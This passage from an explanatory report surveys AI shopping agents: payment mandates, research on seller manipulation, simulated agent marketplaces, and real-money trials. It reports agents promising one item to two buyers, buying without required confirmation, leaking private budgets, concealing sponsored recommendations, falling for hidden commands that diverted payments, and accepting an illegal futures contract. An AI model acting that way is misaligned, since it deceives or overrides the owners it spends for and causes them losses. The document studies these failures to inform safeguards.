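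If the shop had required an AP2 mandate, the sale should have failed, because the user had not signed one for a shirt. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require some agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct the US standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop ways to verify an agent's authority. But Fortune points out that the bill doesn't expressly require records that link the companies involved.

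Even an accurate mandate can't show that the owner wanted a particular purchase. The $190 espresso machine and $200 of food for a nonexistent cat would both pass every check.

Businesses have a similar problem when they change their plans. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that approves four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. It also approves an alternative recipient for each and allows one change. It then decides to send the 12 units to the alternative recipient and leave the other payments unchanged. If the payment system can't check that decision before the payments are due, a hijacked agent can send the 12 units to the original recipient and the other payments to the alternatives. Every payment has a valid signature, but all 24 units go to the wrong recipients.

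Capping the changed payments at 12 units in total wouldn't prevent this, because the three small ones add up to 12. Allowing only one changed payment reduces the worst loss to 16 units. The improvement was smaller in tests with more payments, between about 3% and 17% depending on the data. To avoid the rest of the loss, the system has to learn which plan is current before it pays.

AP2 also doesn't specify who bears a loss. It provides mandates and receipts as evidence, but leaves others to decide how disputes are handled and how records are stored and obtained. It lists the shopping agent, the merchant and the payment companies as possible sources of these records, but not the owner, so an owner should ask for a copy of each mandate when they sign it.

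Card and bank law still determines whether the owner gets a refund. A signed mandate will usually help the bank show that the owner authorized a purchase within the limits. If the credential provider releases a token for the $260 order by mistake, the same mandate helps the owner show that the provider should have refused.

### Automatic, confirm first or forbidden

Some orders fall outside an agent's limits even though the owner would approve them. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes signed mandates that sort an agent's actions into three classes: automatic, confirm first and forbidden. The name comes from the Italian civil-law contract under which one person acts for another. A checkpoint between the agent and outside services enforces the mandate without using an AI model, and refuses anything the mandate doesn't cover.

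The grocery owner could make supermarket orders of up to $200 automatic, require confirmation for orders between $200 and $350, and forbid instalment credit and automatic renewals. The checkpoint would then hold the $260 order and show it to the owner next to the term that required confirmation. If the agent passed the job to a helper, the helper's mandate could be narrower than the agent's but never broader, so an action that needed the owner's confirmation could not become automatic.

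Racioppi's design also handles revocation better than AP2 does. The owner signs a cancellation, which goes to every checkpoint, and a checkpoint refuses all actions if its cancellation information is too old. The design also lets a principal "ratify" an action that the system blocked by adding a signed approval to the log without erasing the refusal. That stretches the legal term, because the agent has not yet carried out the action.

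Racioppi has published a plan for testing the system but no results yet. The plan includes measuring how long people take to confirm an action and how often they give up. Those figures will matter because owners may turn off a system that requires confirmation too often.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) uses similar classes in a machine-readable file of rules that accompanies an agent. Each rule allows an action, denies it or requires escalation to a human. An exception must have a named approver, a reason and an expiry date. Software other than the agent has to enforce the rules, because the agent might misread them as it might any other instructions.

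Banks may need more than three classes. *Provable Compliance* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with eight possible outcomes, including holding a payment for review and marking the evidence as stale or unknown. That makes sense for a company that must screen customers for sanctions, but few households would want to configure it.

More classes wouldn't have helped the camera buyer, who did confirm the mandate. A provider's confirmation screen has to show that the agent may spend $80, whatever classes the provider offers.

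## How AI agents behave when given money

How tightly an owner should limit an AI agent depends on how often it makes bad purchases and how much they cost. Researchers have tested agents in mock shops, in simulated markets and, in a few cases, with real money. An agent can misread an instruction, ignore a limit, fall for a seller's manipulation, or make a poor choice that breaks no rule. A spending cap would have stopped the $260 grocery order, but it can't prevent bad purchases below the cap, such as $200 of food that nobody will eat.

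### What sways a shopping agent

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured what a seller's claims are worth in money. They showed AI models two products with the same price, rating and specifications and asked which one a customer should buy. One description had an extra sentence, such as a claim that the product was a best-seller. They then raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time, and took the resulting price difference as the value of the sentence. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines.

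On GPT-4o, the model tested most fully, a claim to be the top seller with over 100,000 customers was worth 21.4% of the price. A shop could add that claim to the listing for a $150 coffee machine and charge about $32 more than for an equivalent machine without it. An expert recommendation was worth about as much, but only if the expertise was relevant. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth about 2% on a coffee machine. A low-stock warning was worth less than 2%.

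Paying more for a popular product can be reasonable, since popularity is some evidence of quality, but the seller wrote the top-seller claim and the model couldn't check it. The effect varied between models. On headphones, the claim raised the price Claude Sonnet would pay by 8% and the price Llama 3.3 would pay by 15%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer agents may respond differently.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found that an agent's choice also depends on where a product appears on the page. They showed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings and labels. All three models preferred the top row but favored different columns. They estimate that GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left product about 37% of the time if all eight were identical, compared with 12.5%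 by chance. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference.

The same models almost always followed explicit instructions about budget, color or brand. They did worse without such instructions. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products in about 9% of trials when the price difference was small, so an owner who wants the lowest price should ask for it explicitly.

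Providers can also influence which products an agent chooses. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites a 2026 test in which 23 models received commercial instructions in the system prompt, which the user normally doesn't see. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. In the mock shop, where the models had no such instructions, a "Sponsored" label made them less likely to choose a product. An agent's resistance to advertising therefore depends partly on its provider's instructions, and a spending limit doesn't change that.

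### Markets where agents trade with agents

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand market in which AI agents list goods, bargain and buy from each other. The researchers first ran three markets of 100 agents each for 30 simulated days. They then put one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in charge of 20 agents in a copy of each market and ran it for another week. They repeated this with different instructions, for 45 runs in total.

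All five models tried to promise one item to more than one buyer, although their ordinary instructions did not ask them to cheat. One GPT-5.5 agent with a single tablet promised it to two people. The researchers counted 71 such attempts under ordinary instructions and 107 when they also gave the agents sales and buying targets with deadlines. The number of deals also rose by about a third, so part of the increase in attempts reflects more trading.

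Meta suggests that Muse can sell a user's car. If an agent accepts two offers for the same car, the owner may owe damages to the buyer who doesn't get it, even though the agent has spent nothing. Software could prevent this by reserving the car as soon as the agent accepts an offer. The simulated market omitted this safeguard by design, leaving that job to the sellers.

Agents also confirmed deals before inspection or delivery. In the 30-day markets, 88 early confirmations by GPT-5.5 agents went through, as did 321 by DeepSeek agents. On a real marketplace, confirming receipt can release the buyer's money, so a buyer whose agent confirms early may have to pursue a seller who has already been paid.

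*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), an earlier market of this kind built by Microsoft researchers, gave agents requests from simulated customers for restaurant meals or contractors' services. The agents had to search for businesses, question the businesses' own agents, and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search tool gave them the three most suitable businesses.

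The agents made worse choices when they had more options. In the restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had set GPT-5 to do very little reasoning, so it could probably do better than this result.

Agents also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely waited to compare it with a third offer. A business could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by cutting its price.

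Some businesses in the experiment used fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of them, but hidden commands often diverted every payment made by weaker models, including GPT-4o. A model that resists crude tricks may still be swayed by ordinary sales talk. All six models that Buecheler and colleagues compared would pay at least somewhat more for a product with a strong best-seller claim.

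*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found that some consumer agents in its simulated markets kept going back to sellers even when they would have earned more by staying out of the market. An owner who would rather go without than overpay should say so in the agent's instructions.

### Bargaining within a budget

Agents are good at reaching agreements. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain contracts, they agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the gain available to the two sides together. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. These figures don't show whether a buyer's agent paid too much, because a large joint gain can still leave one side with a bad deal.

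*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) measured how often buyers' agents exceeded their budgets and how often they paid more than the retail price. No model exceeded a budget that was at or above retail. The study also included budgets below the seller's cost, where the agent should have declined to buy. Wang and colleagues note that the study did find agents exceeding buyers' budgets, so an agent is least reliable about keeping to a limit when doing so means buying nothing.

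Generous budgets often led agents to pay more than the retail price, particularly after the seller had asked what they could spend. Many revealed their budget despite instructions to keep it private unless disclosure was strictly necessary. For example, an agent that reveals a $1,000 budget while bargaining for a laptop that retails for $700 might pay $850, wasting $150 while staying under budget.

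A price limit that the merchant can read helps the owner in a legal dispute, but a merchant who bargains can also use it to decide how much to ask for. This isn't a problem at a supermarket with fixed prices. For a negotiated purchase, the owner would do better to give the limit only to the payment company, as in AP2.

### Trials with real money

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, began a trial of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon on November 30, 2026. Each model started five businesses, each with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. The agents had no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours.

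GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but did best, with an average loss of $89 per business, because it spent little. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service, which would frustrate an owner who wanted the job done but reassure one worried about hidden commitments. Three days is too short to judge a business, since most need longer to find customers.

An agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, has run a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs since April. By mid-May, Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Some of that money went toward setting up the café, but Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

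A member of Andon Labs' staff blamed the model's limited memory. Once an old order dropped out of the text the model could process at once, Mona could no longer take it into account, whereas a human manager would have seen the boxes. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café was still losing money in November. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and the cost of running the model often matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

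Luna, an agent that managed Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, also bought more than the shop needed, though it ran on a different company's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs gave it a $100,000 budget and a credit card, according to NDTV's *Andon Market*. Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes a surplus of candles, and Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* describes a surplus of toilet seat covers.

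Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is closer to household shopping. In December 2025 the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes beforehand, and the agents then closed deals without asking anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee's agent judged his taste correctly but didn't know what he already owned, and bought him a snowboard identical to the one he had.

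Anthropic also ran the market with some people using a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less on average and sellers with Opus got $2.68 more, each over a tenth of the average price of about $20. The people with the weaker model didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06. Asking an owner to approve each purchase won't catch this loss, because a price can look fair to someone who never sees what a better agent would have paid.

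### Project Vend

In an experiment that began in early 2025, Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its office. Employees talked the agent into giving them discounts and free goods. It also sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking its costs. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent, but expected better tools and models to fix many of the problems.

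In the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic ran the agent on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave it a record of what each item had cost, and told it to research prices before quoting them. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic still gave the agent no means of payment, so a human had to check every purchase.

The agent remained easy to talk into bad commitments. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agent's manager, a second AI agent, drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which the shop would pay the difference if the market price rose. A rise of $1 a pound would have cost the shop $400. The agents dropped the plan after another employee pointed out that it was illegal, because a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. A cap on payments would not have stopped them from agreeing to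 the contract, because no money was due until January.

The manager was also a poor check on leniency toward customers. It refused more than a hundred requests for lenient financial treatment but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thought the manager shared the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model. Large commitments are therefore better left to a human.

### Purchases nobody approved

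Riedl and Desai's example of a dozen eggs bought for $31.43 was a real purchase. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator misread the instruction to search as an instruction to buy, and it ordered the eggs without requesting the confirmation that OpenAI had designed it to seek before any purchase. A $200 spending cap would not have prevented the purchase, but withholding the card from Operator until Fowler approved the order would have.

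The snowboard purchase, by contrast, was authorized, because the buyer had agreed in advance that the agent could make deals without asking him. He would probably have refused this one. The agent made it because it lacked information that it would have learned by asking him one question.

Well-documented cases like these are rare, partly because outsiders can seldom see what the user asked for. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that American banks found agents in customers' accounts, some of them attempting transactions, and couldn't tell whether those agents were following their users' instructions.

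A few stories aren't enough to show how often ordinary users' agents go wrong. Suppose 10 million people each make one purchase a month through an agent, and one purchase in 1,000 is a mistake. That would be 10,000 mistakes a month, and most would end in a return that no journalist heard about. Laboratory tests don't show the rate either. Their designers choose difficult situations, which probably exaggerates the number of errors, while the people in Project Deal who got worse prices had no complaints. Providers could publish a better estimate by counting purchases, returns and disputes, and by checking a random sample of orders against the original requests. Until they do, an owner who uses the ask-first rule has to guess the chance of an unwanted purchase.

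### What a hard limit can stop

A hard limit is a spending limit enforced by software outside the agent, so the agent can't exceed it even if it convinces itself that it should. Hard limits work best against the failure that is easiest to define.

| Failure | Example | What a hard limit does |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored limit | Agreeing to a price above the budget | Blocks the payment |
| Misread instruction | Buying eggs instead of looking for them | Blocks it only if the purchase needs approval or exceeds the cap |
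| Manipulation by a seller | Paying a fifth more for a claimed best-seller | Limits the loss, but allows any overpayment below the cap |
| Poor choice within the limits | 3,000 gloves or a second snowboard | Allows it, unless the owner also limited the quantity or type of goods |

Zhang and colleagues call the remaining gap "misuse under valid authorization". Limiting who an agent can pay helps against a fraudster who wants money sent elsewhere, but not against a permitted shop that exaggerates. A manipulated agent may also help set the wrong limit, as in the attack on AP2 that produced an $80 mandate for a $50 camera.

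Better information would prevent many of the poor choices. Software could compare each order with what the agent has already bought and hold anything that looks like a duplicate. That check would have stopped the order for Mona's gloves, provided the record of past orders was stored outside the model's limited memory. It would not have stopped the order for the snowboard, because the agent hadn't bought the first one.

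### One model in many households

Even careful employees sometimes forget an order or pay too much. An AI agent may make these mistakes less often, and it doesn't keep the change for itself. But copies of one model can share the same mistakes, as Anthropic warned after its first shop experiment.

Suppose a seller makes a misleading claim to 10,000 households, and each household's servant has a 1% chance of believing it. If the servants judge independently, the seller will fool about 100 of them. Now suppose all the households use the same AI model instead, which has a 1% chance of believing any given claim and responds the same way in every household. The seller will still fool 100 households on average, but will usually fool none and occasionally fool all 10,000.

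The seller can also practise privately on a copy of the model. If it tries 100 different claims, each with an independent 1% chance of working, it has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, which it can then use on every household. A swindler who practised on one servant would learn much less about the next. Real agents respond somewhat less uniformly, because they have different instructions and some randomness, but many can still share a weakness.

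Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite a product's description after studying competitors' sales. One rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the model acting as the shopper. In a small trial by Buecheler and colleagues, the claim that scored best in testing was worth 13.3 percentage points more than the average of the nine they tried. Neither study used a hidden command or an obvious lie.

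A model update can change what agents buy for every household at once, even if no owner has changed an instruction. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model switched from favoring the bottom row of a mock shop's page to favoring the top row, and sales shifted between products. A provider should therefore repeat its shopping tests before each update and release the update to a small share of users first.

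A household's spending limit won't catch a mistake that many agents make at once, because one odd $40 order looks harmless. The provider can see when 10,000 agents buy the same obscure product within an hour, and it could pause those orders until a person has reviewed them.
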